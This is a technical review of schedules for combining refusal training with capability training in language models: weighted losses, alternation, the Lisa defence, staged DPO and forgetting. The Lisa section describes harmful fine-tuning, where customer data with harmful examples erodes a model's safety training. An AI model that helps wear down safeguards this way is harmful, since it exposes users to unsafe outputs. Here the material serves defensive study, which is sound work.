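The more practical objection to fixed weights is that finding them takes a lot of compute. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for each front, and a developer can rarely do more than one full run of a large model. Corrado and colleagues' method takes about as much compute as two ordinary DPO runs, much less than a sweep. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed but chooses them from measurements made early in training. In its experiments, good weights tended to give the tasks' gradients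 similar sizes, which a developer can check without training dozens of models to the end.

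## Alternating between the objectives in short blocks

The result of alternating training depends heavily on the *block length*, the number of consecutive steps on one objective before switching to the other. A block can be anywhere from one step to thousands of steps long.

### Random turns follow the weighted sum

A random draw of the objective at every step has the same average effect as mixing the training data in fixed shares. If the draw picks suppression with probability w_S and capability with probability w_C, the expected update under plain gradient descent is

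−η (w_S ∇L_S + w_C ∇L_C),

which is also the update for the weighted sum w_S L_S + w_C L_C. So if alternation does better or worse than a weighted sum with the same weights, the difference has to come from long blocks, an adaptive choice of objective, noise, or the memory of the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

In the toy problem, when each step's objective is chosen at random with equal probabilities, the average of θ settles at 0, as with equal weights. But θ keeps fluctuating around that average with a standard deviation of 0.23, because chance sometimes produces several suppression steps in a row. Strictly alternating single steps keeps θ within about 0.05 of 0. With random choice, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07.

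In the toy problem, the average follows the weighted sum exactly over any number of steps because the gradients are linear in θ. In a language model, the match is exact for one step but only approximate over many steps.

### Block length and the last block

After K steps on one objective, a share r = 0.9^K of the distance to that objective's optimum remains. A suppression block therefore moves θ to 1 − r(1 − θ). With equal blocks, training settles into a cycle in which each suppression block starts at −s and ends at s. Then s = 1 − r(1 + s), so

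s = (1 − r)/(1 + r).

| Block length K | r | θ swings between | Equally weighted loss at the end of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | ±0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | ±0.48 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.005 | ±0.99 | 0.99 |

Both objectives get the same number of steps in every row, and θ is always centred on 0. But when blocks are long, the final θ depends on which objective was trained last. With K = 10, the suppression loss is 0.13 if training stops after a suppression block and 1.10 if it stops after a capability block.

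Unequal blocks make this worse for the objective with fewer steps. Alternating one suppression step with nine capability steps keeps θ between −0.69 and −0.88, close to the −0.8 that a weighted sum with weights of 1:9 would give. Alternating 10 suppression steps with 90 capability steps keeps the same ratio, but θ swings between 0.30 and −1.00. If training ends on a capability block, almost none of the effect of the suppression training remains.

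The size of the swing depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps in a block. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give a swing of ±0.05, the same as one step at 0.1. A developer can therefore keep long blocks and still shrink the swing by lowering the learning rate towards the end of training.

### How Adam changes the balance

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and the squared gradient, v. It moves the parameter by about η·m/√v.

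If a developer using Adam triples the weight on the suppression loss, every gradient in a long suppression block triples. Adam's m and √v then triple too, so their ratio, which sets the step, stays the same. A constant loss weight therefore has almost no effect once the previous block's gradients have decayed out of the averages. To favour suppression by 3:1, the developer has to give it three times as many steps or a higher learning rate. In a weighted sum, the weights still matter because both gradients enter the same averages and only their common scale cancels.

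The optimizer's running averages, m and v, carry over from one block to the next. With the usual settings, m covers roughly the last ten steps and v roughly the last thousand. Suppose a parameter's gradients have size 10 in a capability block and size 1, in the opposite direction, in the suppression block that follows. For the first 22 steps after the switch, m still points in the direction set by the capability block. After 100 steps the direction is right, but the steps are only about a tenth of their normal size, because v still reflects the large gradients. In blocks of this length, shared averages act as a hidden weight in favour of the objective with larger gradients. Keeping separate averages for each objective removes this hidden weight, but it also cancels any loss weights the developer chose, even in blocks of one step.

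With Adam, random turns also no longer match the weighted sum exactly. At θ = 0.5 the two toy gradients are −0.5 and 1.5. An equally weighted sum gives a gradient of 0.5 every time, so m/√v is 1. Random turns give the same average gradient, but the average squared gradient is 1.25, so m/√v is about 0.45. Alternation therefore takes smaller steps than mixing on parameters where the objectives' gradients conflict.

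### Alternating preference training and fine-tuning

The main theoretical case for alternation comes from Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. Their two objectives were DPO on human preferences and SFT on example answers. They measured success by how close a trained model brings the weighted sum λL_DPO + (1 − λ)L_SFT to its lowest possible value.

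They first prove that finishing one objective before starting the other can fail no matter how long training lasts. The theorem assumes a simplified model in which each answer's score is linear in the parameters, as if training changed only the last layer, and the features behind the scores are bounded. Under these assumptions, there are datasets for which DPO followed by equally long SFT leaves the weighted sum of the two objectives a fixed amount above its minimum, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

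The example in the proof has one parameter and one training example for each objective. DPO always pushes the parameter down and SFT always pushes it up. After two long stages the parameter ends above 0, where the equally weighted loss is at least 0.25 higher than its minimum. The proof covers only λ = 0.5, but the example should also work for other values, since a longer second stage pushes the parameter further up and the DPO loss grows without limit. Similarly, in the toy problem, a full suppression stage followed by a full capability stage ends at θ = −1, where the equally weighted loss is 1 instead of 0.5.

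The theorem shows that bad datasets exist, but it doesn't show that typical datasets are bad. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in their real data and found some similar prompts with very different answers, but they describe this evidence as less conclusive than their constructed example.

Their first remedy, ALRIGHT, is the random draw described above, in which each step is a DPO step with probability λ. They prove that, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√T over T steps, the expected gap to the best weighted sum shrinks at least as fast as log T/√T. Going from 10,000 steps to a million lowers that bound by a factor of about seven. They analyze ALRIGHT as noisy gradient descent on the weighted sum, so the proof is no reason to expect better results than mixing. The argument for ALRIGHT over mixing is that it takes less computation, because each step needs only one of the two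 gradients.

MAXRIGHT, the second remedy, chooses the objective adaptively. It compares

λ(L_DPO − L*_DPO) and (1 − λ)(L_SFT − L*_SFT),

where L* is the lowest loss reached by training on that objective alone, and updates on whichever is larger. This is a different target from the weighted sum. In the toy problem with weights of 3:1 in favour of suppression, the rule hovers around θ = 0.27, where the two weighted losses are equal, while the weighted sum settles at 0.5. The same rule can also select the middle one of the three models with losses (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0), which no fixed weights can. With λ = 0.5, its larger weighted loss is 0.3, against 0.5 for the other two.

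Evaluating both losses at every step takes time and memory, so Fernando and colleagues also tried evaluating them only every k steps and using the older values in between. With k = 1, the small model Pythia-1B stayed near the best values of both losses. With k = 1,000, it swung widely between them and ended much further away. This is the paper's clearest direct evidence that long blocks do damage, although k sets how often the rule checks both losses, not the exact length of a block.

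The larger experiment used Llama-3-8B. The table gives win rates and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the preference data.

| Method | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
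| Mixing | 73.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Fernando and colleagues write that their methods "consistently surpass the baselines" on MMLU, but the table does not support this. MAXRIGHT has the lowest MMLU score of the four methods at λ = 0.25, and ALRIGHT has the lowest at λ = 0.5. Mixing has the lowest win rate of the three joint methods at the two lower values of λ and the highest at λ = 0.75. ALRIGHT's MMLU score falls by two points and then rises by almost three as λ increases, which looks more like noise than an effect of λ.

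All three joint methods beat separate stages on win rate by at least 18 points. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, because the staged runs finished with DPO on the preference data. Different stopping rules may have contributed, since the joint runs stopped early once they reached a reference front, which came from a run of ALRIGHT, while the staged runs always continued to the end.

Mixing took up to 58% longer than separate stages on Llama, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took little or no extra time. These two methods save time over mixing only when the objectives need different kinds of data and separate calculations, as DPO and SFT do. When refusals and helpful answers are both ordinary SFT examples, a developer can put them in one batch without extra computation.

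These experiments show that alternation can roughly match mixing when the two objectives are general preferences and instruction following, but they don't measure refusal separately. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), on training models to reason, cites the same paper on forgetting between stages but adds a weighted SFT loss to the DPO loss instead of alternating.

### Lisa and the problem of drift

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied alternation directly to safety. In its setting, a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. The suppression objective is to train on the company's set of harmful prompts with safe answers, and the capability objective is to train on the customer's data. Any harmful examples in the customer's data also train the model to comply with harmful requests, so the two objectives conflict more than usual.

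In the plain version, training alternates between K₁ steps on the company's safety data and K₂ steps on the customer's data. The defaults were K₁ = 100 and K₂ = 900. The researchers measured a *harmful score*, the share of answers to 1,000 unseen malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. They also measured accuracy on the customer's task, which was usually classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

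Plain alternation worked only when safety training took up most of the steps. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful examples in the customer's data. The last two columns show results with a proximal term, a penalty that limits how far the model's weights move within a block.

| Safety / customer steps | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, with penalty | Task accuracy, with penalty |
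|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 34.0% | 33.8% | 3.6% |
| 900 / 100 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 94.6% |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0% | 37.9% | 94.4% |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4% | 40.9% | 95.1% |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6% | 32.0% | 86.0% |

Plain alternation lowered the harmful score by less than six points compared with using no safety data, even though half the steps were on safety data. We would expect a similar result from the toy problem, because each cycle ended with customer data.

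Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results to *drift*, the distance between the parameters at the end of one block and at the end of the next. The runs with 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps had the least drift and the lowest loss on the safety data. In the toy problem, drift is twice the swing, so it grows from 0.11 for blocks of one step to 1.98 for blocks of 50. The correlation in the real runs doesn't prove that drift causes the harm, because changing the allocation of steps also changes the amount of safety training.

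Lisa's remedy is the proximal term. If a block starts from parameters θ₀, training minimises

L(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where L is the loss for the current objective and ρ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near θ₀. Each new block starts from the end of the last one, so the reference point moves. Adam does not cancel this penalty as it cancels a constant loss weight, because what matters is the size of the penalty relative to the loss in the same block.

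In the toy problem, a suppression block that solves the penalized problem exactly ends where (θ − 1) + ρ(θ − θ₀) = 0, so r = ρ/(1 + ρ) and the swing is 1/(1 + 2ρ). The swing is ±0.83 for ρ = 0.1, ±0.33 for ρ = 1, and ±0.05 for ρ = 10. With a strong penalty, a block behaves like a single gradient step no matter how long it is.

Across customer datasets with 0% to 30% harmful examples, the average harmful score was 48.3% for plain fine-tuning, 46.1% for plain alternation, 43.3% for mixing in safety data and 39.6% for Lisa. The model scored about 34% before any customer training, so plain fine-tuning raised the score by about 14 points. Plain alternation prevented only about two points of that increase, and Lisa prevented about nine. Task accuracy was between 94.7% and 95.4% for all four methods.

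The comparison between mixing and alternation isn't well matched. Alternation drew on 10,000 safety examples but trained on them in only a tenth of its steps. Mixing used 1,000 safety examples and 5,000 customer examples, so about a sixth of its data was for safety. The ranking also changed with the task. On GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, plain alternation averaged a harmful score of 46.5% and an accuracy of 17.9% across three models, compared with 48.1% and 17.1% for mixing. Lisa cut the harmful score to 36.2%, but two of the three models were about four points less accurate than with plain fine-tuning.

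Much of Lisa's protection seems to come from keeping the model close to a safe starting point. With the penalty but no safety data, the average harmful score was 32.5% and task accuracy was 87.0%. Adding the safety blocks let the model learn the customer's task properly but raised the harmful score by about seven points.

### What Lisa's convergence theorem bounds

Huang and colleagues also prove that Lisa converges when ρ is larger than the smoothness constant of the losses, a bound on how fast their gradients can change. The proof assumes that every block solves its problem exactly and that the losses meet some standard conditions on their shape. They present the result as convergence to a stationary point of the combined loss, where its gradient is zero.

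But the quantity that goes to zero is

∇L_S(θ̃) + ∇L_C(θ),

where θ̃ is the end of a safety block and θ is the end of a customer block. These are two different models. In the toy problem with ρ = 2, the cycle runs between θ̃ = 0.2 and θ = −0.2. The suppression gradient at 0.2 is −0.8 and the capability gradient at −0.2 is 0.8, so the sum is zero. But the gradient of L_S + L_C at the final model, θ = −0.2, is −0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees that the cycle settles down, not that its two ends meet. The ends come together only as ρ grows.

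### Results on newer models

Both papers are from 2024 and used models that are now old. Two papers from 2026 tested Lisa again, each as a baseline for its own new method. The table gives harmful scores after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, with GSM8K as the customer's task.

| Paper and model | Plain fine-tuning | Mixing in safety data | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 21.5% | 26.8% |
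| *Jailbreak to Protect*, Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% | 18.5% | 7.7% |
| *Jailbreak to Protect*, Qwen3-4B | 72.2% | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| *Surgery* (2026), Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | – | 14.8% |
| *Surgery*, Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | – | 32.2% |
| *Surgery*, Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | – | 17.2% |

Mixing did better than Lisa on Llama-3-8B, including when the customer's task was classifying sentiment or news, but Lisa did better on the other two models. Mixing's advantage on Llama disappeared with more harmful data because both methods failed. When half of the customer's examples were harmful, the harmful score was 66% with mixing and 64% with Lisa.

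Lisa cut Gemma-2-9B's harmful score by 51 points in one of the two papers and raised it by five in the other. *Surgery* updated all of the model's parameters, while *Jailbreak to Protect* trained only small added matrices, and the harmful examples also came from different collections. Whatever the reason for the gap, a developer cannot assume that settings that worked in one setup will work in another.

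The most informative result for choosing a schedule comes from testing Lisa with different values of ρ on Llama-3-8B. With ρ = 0.01, Lisa is practically plain alternation, and its harmful score was 73.6%, barely below the 75.2% with no protection. The score fell to 55.8% with ρ = 1 and 26.8% with ρ = 10. Mixing in 100 safety examples for every 1,000 customer examples gave 21.5%. Alternation spent a similar share of its training on safety data, a tenth of its steps, so if the equivalence in expectation held for long blocks, plain alternation should have scored about as well as mixing. The two methods may have differed in other ways, such as the number of distinct safety examples, but a gap of 52 points is hard to explain unless each block undid the effect of the one before it.

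The extra time and memory Lisa needs have also varied. In the original experiments, 1,000 steps with Lisa took 8% longer than with plain fine-tuning. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Lisa took 11.4 minutes, compared with 4.2 for mixing and 3.9 for plain fine-tuning. In *Surgery*, it roughly doubled the running time and raised memory use from 97 to 148 GB, probably because the penalty needs a stored copy of every parameter being trained.

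All of these papers measure harmful answers and accuracy on the customer's task, but none measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. Some of the models with lower harmful scores may therefore also refuse more harmless requests.

Work on reasoning suggests that how much one block undoes another depends on more than the number of steps. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT moved the parameters much further than reinforcement learning did with the same learning rate and amount of data. Part of the reason may be that noisy gradients partly cancel from step to step and so produce less movement, even though Adam normalizes their scale. The researchers froze the parameters that reinforcement learning had changed most before each SFT block and unfroze them afterwards. They also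 trained only on the words about which the model was most uncertain. A developer alternating between refusal training by SFT and capability training by reinforcement learning might face the same imbalance, with the refusal blocks overwriting the capability gains.

Blocks clearly beat a weighted sum in one recent case outside language models. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained a controller for a simulated racing car to imitate demonstrations, following each imitation step with a block of safety steps. With a suitable weight, 1% of the controller's runs broke a safety limit, compared with 15% without safety training and about 6% with the best weighted penalty. Its lap times matched those of unrestricted imitation.

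Cao and Borrelli's safety loss is zero for any action inside the safe set, so a long safety block stops changing the controller once the car's actions are safe. The toy suppression loss keeps pushing θ until it reaches 1. Refusal training on a fixed set of examples is more like the toy loss, because the model can keep growing more confident in its refusals. Cao and Borrelli attribute their gain to the data that the safer controller collected during training rather than to the conditions in their theory, which the racing task did not meet. Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset would not have that advantage.

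## Training in separate stages, one objective after the other

Staged training is alternation with one very long block for each objective. It also happens whenever a company takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tunes it for its own purposes.

In the toy problem, blocks of 50 steps were long enough for the second objective to erase almost all of the first one's effect. A shorter second stage would preserve more of it. After 50 suppression steps from θ = 0, three capability steps would stop at θ = 0.45, close to the 0.5 that a weighted sum with weights of 3:1 would give. A developer who knows when to stop can therefore balance the two objectives by adjusting the length of the second stage instead of setting a weight.

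### The forgetting argument

The usual objection to staged training is that the model forgets the first objective while it learns the second. The argument has three premises:

1. The second stage's loss has no term for the first objective.
2. The two objectives' gradients oppose each other, so progress on the second is a loss on the first.
3. No later training restores what the second stage removes.

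If all three conditions hold, the first objective's gains keep shrinking throughout the second stage. The conditions hold in the toy problem and in the example Fernando and colleagues use to prove that two long stages can miss the best compromise between the objectives.

Each of them can fail in practice. An SFT loss on helpful answers has no term for refusals, but a DPO loss contains a reference model, which in staged training is often the model from the end of the first stage. The loss then pulls the second stage back towards what the first one taught. Suppose the toy capability stage starts at θ = 1, where a complete suppression stage ends, and includes Lisa's penalty for moving away from that point. The penalty, (ρ/2)(θ − 1)², is exactly ρ times the suppression loss, so the capability stage settles at (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1). For ρ = 3 this is 0.5, the same point that a weighted sum reaches with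 a weight of 3 on suppression and 1 on capability.

The two objectives may also be unrelated or even support each other. But forgetting can occur even when they don't oppose each other. When the first loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, so the second loss's gradient can't oppose it, but a long enough move in almost any direction will still raise the first loss.

### Safety training that survived in agents

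Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected to find forgetting but mostly did not. Plaut tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A grader model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. In one task, the user asks for a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to be increased without specifying the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record before training, but asked for the dose after safety training.

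To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 language models on every task and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least two points. Plaut then used DPO to train four models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on pairs ranked by the average of both scores. Half of the tasks were used for training and half for testing, and each test used a different grader from the one that had scored the training data.

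Plaut measures the persistence of safety as

[Safety(S, then H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

where S stands for training on safety and H for training on helpfulness. A value of 0 means that the helpfulness stage erased the safety stage, and a value of 1 means that it had no effect on safety. The formula for helpfulness swaps the two. The table gives the results for two settings of β, the DPO parameter that limits how far the model moves from its reference.

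| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 | Safety kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% | −10% | −21% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% | −12% | 1% |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 11% | 4% |

On average, the models kept 84% of their safety gain after later helpfulness training, but lost almost all of their helpfulness gain after later safety training. The pull toward the reference model does not explain this difference because, as Plaut points out, the first stage also had a reference model and still moved the models much further than the second stage did.

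A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. The toy problem reproduces the pattern with a suppression stage that runs to θ = 1 and a capability stage of a single step. 82% of the suppression gain survives a later capability stage, but none of the capability gain survives a later suppression stage. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out.

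It is also possible that the two objectives barely conflicted in the data. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated across the attempts used for training (R² = 0.01, meaning that a straight line accounts for 1% of the variation), so preferring the more helpful attempt did not usually mean preferring the more dangerous one.

The trained models do show a trade-off. Plaut plotted each model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, and the points from all the training orders lay near one downward line (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once produced another point near that line, even though the data included attempts by models such as GPT-5.1 that scored well on both. The schedule determined where a model ended up along the line but did not improve the trade-off. Joint training had the least chance of improving it, however, because it had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs,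 depending on the grader, compared with more than 10,000 for each objective alone.

The study covers one benchmark and four fairly small models, and Plaut trained only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. A more important limitation for refusal is that safety on ToolEmu mostly doesn't mean refusing harmful requests. Most of the requests are legitimate, and refusing to send firefighters to a fire could be the least safe response. An agent that offers the user clear options before acting typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that refuses outright typically scores 3 and 0. Helpfulness training should therefore discourage refusing much more than offering options. Earlier studies of chat models, which Plaut reviews, repeatedly found that further fine-tuning weakens refusal, sometimes even when the new data is harmless.

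### The same pairs of objectives in both orders

How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on which two objectives a developer trains it on in sequence. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. The model from the end of the first stage was the reference model for the second. They scored fixed, held-out pairs of answers using two measures. The *margin* is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, with the original model as the reference, averaged over the pairs. The *accuracy* is the share of pairs for which that quantity is above zero, with ties counting half, so the original model scores 50% by definition.

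The table tracks the objective trained first in each run. The last column gives accuracy on that same objective for a model trained only on the other one, measured after the first stage of the run in the opposite order.

| Dataset and order | Margin of first objective, before → after second stage | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy if trained only on the other objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 41.1% |
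| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 51.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 85.8% |
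| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 84.3% |

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, training on the second objective weakened the first in both orders. The harmlessness margin fell by 24% during helpfulness training, and the helpfulness margin fell by 69% during harmlessness training. Both margins stayed above those of the original model.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin rose during helpfulness training. Many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and the first stage produced a margin 15 times that on HH-RLHF. The preferred answers in the helpfulness pairs were mostly benign, so the second stage seldom rewarded the behaviour the first had suppressed. When the order was reversed, the average helpfulness margin doubled, but accuracy fell by ten points. Accuracy is probably the better guide here,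 because large gains on some pairs can raise the average while other pairs get worse.

The last column of the table predicts the outcome well. In the three runs where training on the second objective alone raised accuracy on the first far above 50%, the model retained the first objective. In the other five, the first objective lost between 6 and 11 points. Two of those five had a nearly neutral second objective, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.4%, and their losses of 9 and 10 points were no smaller than those from objectives that clearly worked against each other. This suggests that the second objective does damage unless it actively supports the first, though the evidence is only eight runs with a single random seed. A developer could check for this with little compute by training a copy of the model on the second objective alone and testing it on the first.

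Bhandari and colleagues trained only in sequence, so some of these losses may occur with any compromise between the objectives. A model trained on the mixture might have done no better on HH-RLHF. The researchers also scored existing answers rather than new ones written by the models, so the rise in the harmlessness margin does not establish that the model still refused harmful prompts, or that it answered borderline ones.

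### Whether the gradients oppose each other

Bhandari and colleagues also tested directly whether the two objectives oppose each other. Several times during the second stage, they computed the current gradient and the gradient of the first objective on a fixed batch, and took the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of −1 means the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 that they are at right angles, and 1 that they point the same way.

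The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028. Taken at face value, a cosine of −0.007 means that a small step on the second objective undoes less than a hundredth of what an equal step on the first would gain. Opposition that small could hardly explain a 69% loss. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the loss more likely has indirect causes, such as gradual movement of the parameters or the unequal strength of the two objectives. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only the adapter parameters and one reference batch.

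The results on UltraFeedback give a stronger reason for doubt. Training on honesty alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%, slightly higher than training on instruction following did. When honesty training came after instruction-following training, it nearly doubled the instruction-following margin. The two objectives clearly push the model in the same direction, yet the measured cosine was only +0.004. The cosine could therefore also be near zero when two objectives conflict.

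Noise may be the reason. The gradient from a small batch is the average gradient plus a random part that depends on the examples drawn. If the average gradient is only a tenth as long as each measured gradient, the gradients from two batches of the same objective would have a cosine of about 0.01. Measuring this same-objective cosine would show how much noise shrinks the cosines between different objectives.

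In a second check, Bhandari and colleagues compared the direction in which the second stage moved the weights with the adapter at the end of the first stage, and again found right angles. This check is not very informative because nearly all of the adapter's length at that point was left over from its random start. A low-rank adapter starts as one matrix of random numbers and one of zeros. With the usual initialisation, the random numbers in 224 adapters of rank 32 have a total length of about √(224 × 32/3) = 48.9, and the adapters measured after the first stage had lengths from 48.8 to 49.4. A second stage that exactly reversed the first would therefore still appear to move at right angles to it.

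### Carrying the first objective forward in the reference model

Under some conditions, training in two stages should produce exactly the same model as joint training. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proves this for its method, SACPO, which is meant to find the most helpful model whose average safety score meets a set threshold.

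Let r be the helpfulness score of an answer and g its safety score. The first stage maximises the average of r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model p₀, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. The best solution is known exactly:

p₁(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r/β).

The second stage starts from p₁, uses it as the new reference, and maximises the average of g with a penalty of β/λ. Its solution is

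p₂(y | x) ∝ p₁(y | x) · exp(λg/β) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp((r + λg)/β).

The last expression is also the solution of a single stage that maximises r + λg. With the right λ, it is the most helpful model that meets the safety threshold. Since the two exponentials multiply, their order makes no difference.

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a harmful prompt or refuse it. If the helpfulness stage multiplies the odds of answering by 4 and the safety stage divides them by 12, the final odds are 1 to 3, and the model refuses 75% of the time whichever stage comes first. On a harmless prompt, where answering and refusing are equally safe, the safety stage in the ideal case leaves the odds of answering at 4 to 1 and causes no over-refusal.

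The forgetting argument's premise about the second stage's loss fails here because that loss still includes the first objective through the reference model. Plain SFT has no reference model, so the proof does not apply when the second stage is plain SFT.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The penalty must be this form of the divergence, because other forms do not produce exponentials that multiply. Some model must exist that exceeds the safety threshold rather than just meeting it, which is easy to arrange with a model that refuses often. Each stage must reach its exact optimum. The developer must also know the right λ, which Wachi and colleagues approximate by trying a range of values.

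When the scores have to be learned from data, the theory allows large errors. Assuming that both scores are linear in known features of the answer, Wachi and colleagues bound how much helpfulness the model loses and how far it breaches the safety limit. These bounds contain the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines the uncertainty in the scores with the error in λ. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 7 when Γ is 0.1 and about 22,000 when Γ is 0.5.

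Another difference between the proof and DPO training may explain why training on HH-RLHF caused forgetting even though the second stage also used the first stage's model as the reference. The penalty in the proof covers every prompt, but a DPO loss covers only the pairs in its own dataset, and fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both halves of the HH-RLHF data. The second loss therefore did not directly penalize changes in the model's responses to nearly all of the first-stage prompts.

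Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO by training Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 hostile ones. DPO on helpfulness followed by DPO on safety greatly improved safety but slightly reduced helpfulness. The resulting model scored higher on both measures than one trained with Safe RLHF, a more complicated method that trains on both objectives at once. Varying β/λ changed the balance between helpfulness and safety.

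The two orders gave broadly similar models, as the theory predicts, except that training for safety first gave noticeably different results at β/λ = 0.01. The comparison was not exact, because β was 0.1 with helpfulness first and 0.01 with safety first. KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, worked well in the helpfulness stage but did much worse than DPO in the safety stage.

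Wachi and colleagues also found a way to adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety after training. They trained the second stage with a deliberately large λ, which made the model overcautious, then averaged its parameters with those of the helpful model from the first stage. Changing the proportions gave different trade-offs without more training, and the method did better than averaging two models trained separately on helpfulness and safety. A developer whose safety stage has made a model too cautious may therefore be able to correct it without repeating the stage, as long as the earlier checkpoint still exists.

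### Reinforcement learning one domain at a time

Researchers at Nvidia used staged training on a much larger scale in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with SFT and then five stages of reinforcement learning, each on its own kind of task. The earlier models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were instead trained on a blend of prompts from different domains in one stage.

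Much of the case for separate stages is practical. Checking a mathematical answer takes far less time than running a program against its tests, so a blended batch holds up the mathematics results until the code has been tested. Separate stages also let developers set the answer length, learning rate and sampling temperature for each domain. The table shows the scores after each stage for the 8-billion-parameter model that works both with and without extended reasoning.

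| After training on | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat quality (ArenaHard) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 70.8 | 70.0 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Human preferences | 50.1 | 90.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 90.4 | 88.0 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 92.1 | 87.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Competitive coding | 90.7 | 87.8 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
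| Software engineering | 90.2 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

Most later stages changed earlier results by only a point or two. Wang and colleagues give four reasons. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so it keeps producing old behaviours as long as they earn reward. Training raises the average reward without forcing the model to copy exact words. The rewards overlap, since accurate and concise answers score well in every domain. Finally, the researchers kept the prompts for different stages distinct and trained general skills before specialised ones.

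The large exception in the table is the instruction-following score, which fell by 14 to 21 points across the three models after training on human preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that resembled those in the test and a reward model whose preferences clashed with strict instructions. They say forgetting can still occur under these conditions. The next stage restored the score. Reversing the order of these two stages gave much worse results.

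For the two models that always reason at length, the instruction-following stage was partly joint training, which combined objectives that conflicted. A checker that looked only at the instructions would give full marks to a badly written summary of the right length, so the researchers added a human-preference score to the reward whenever an answer met the instructions.

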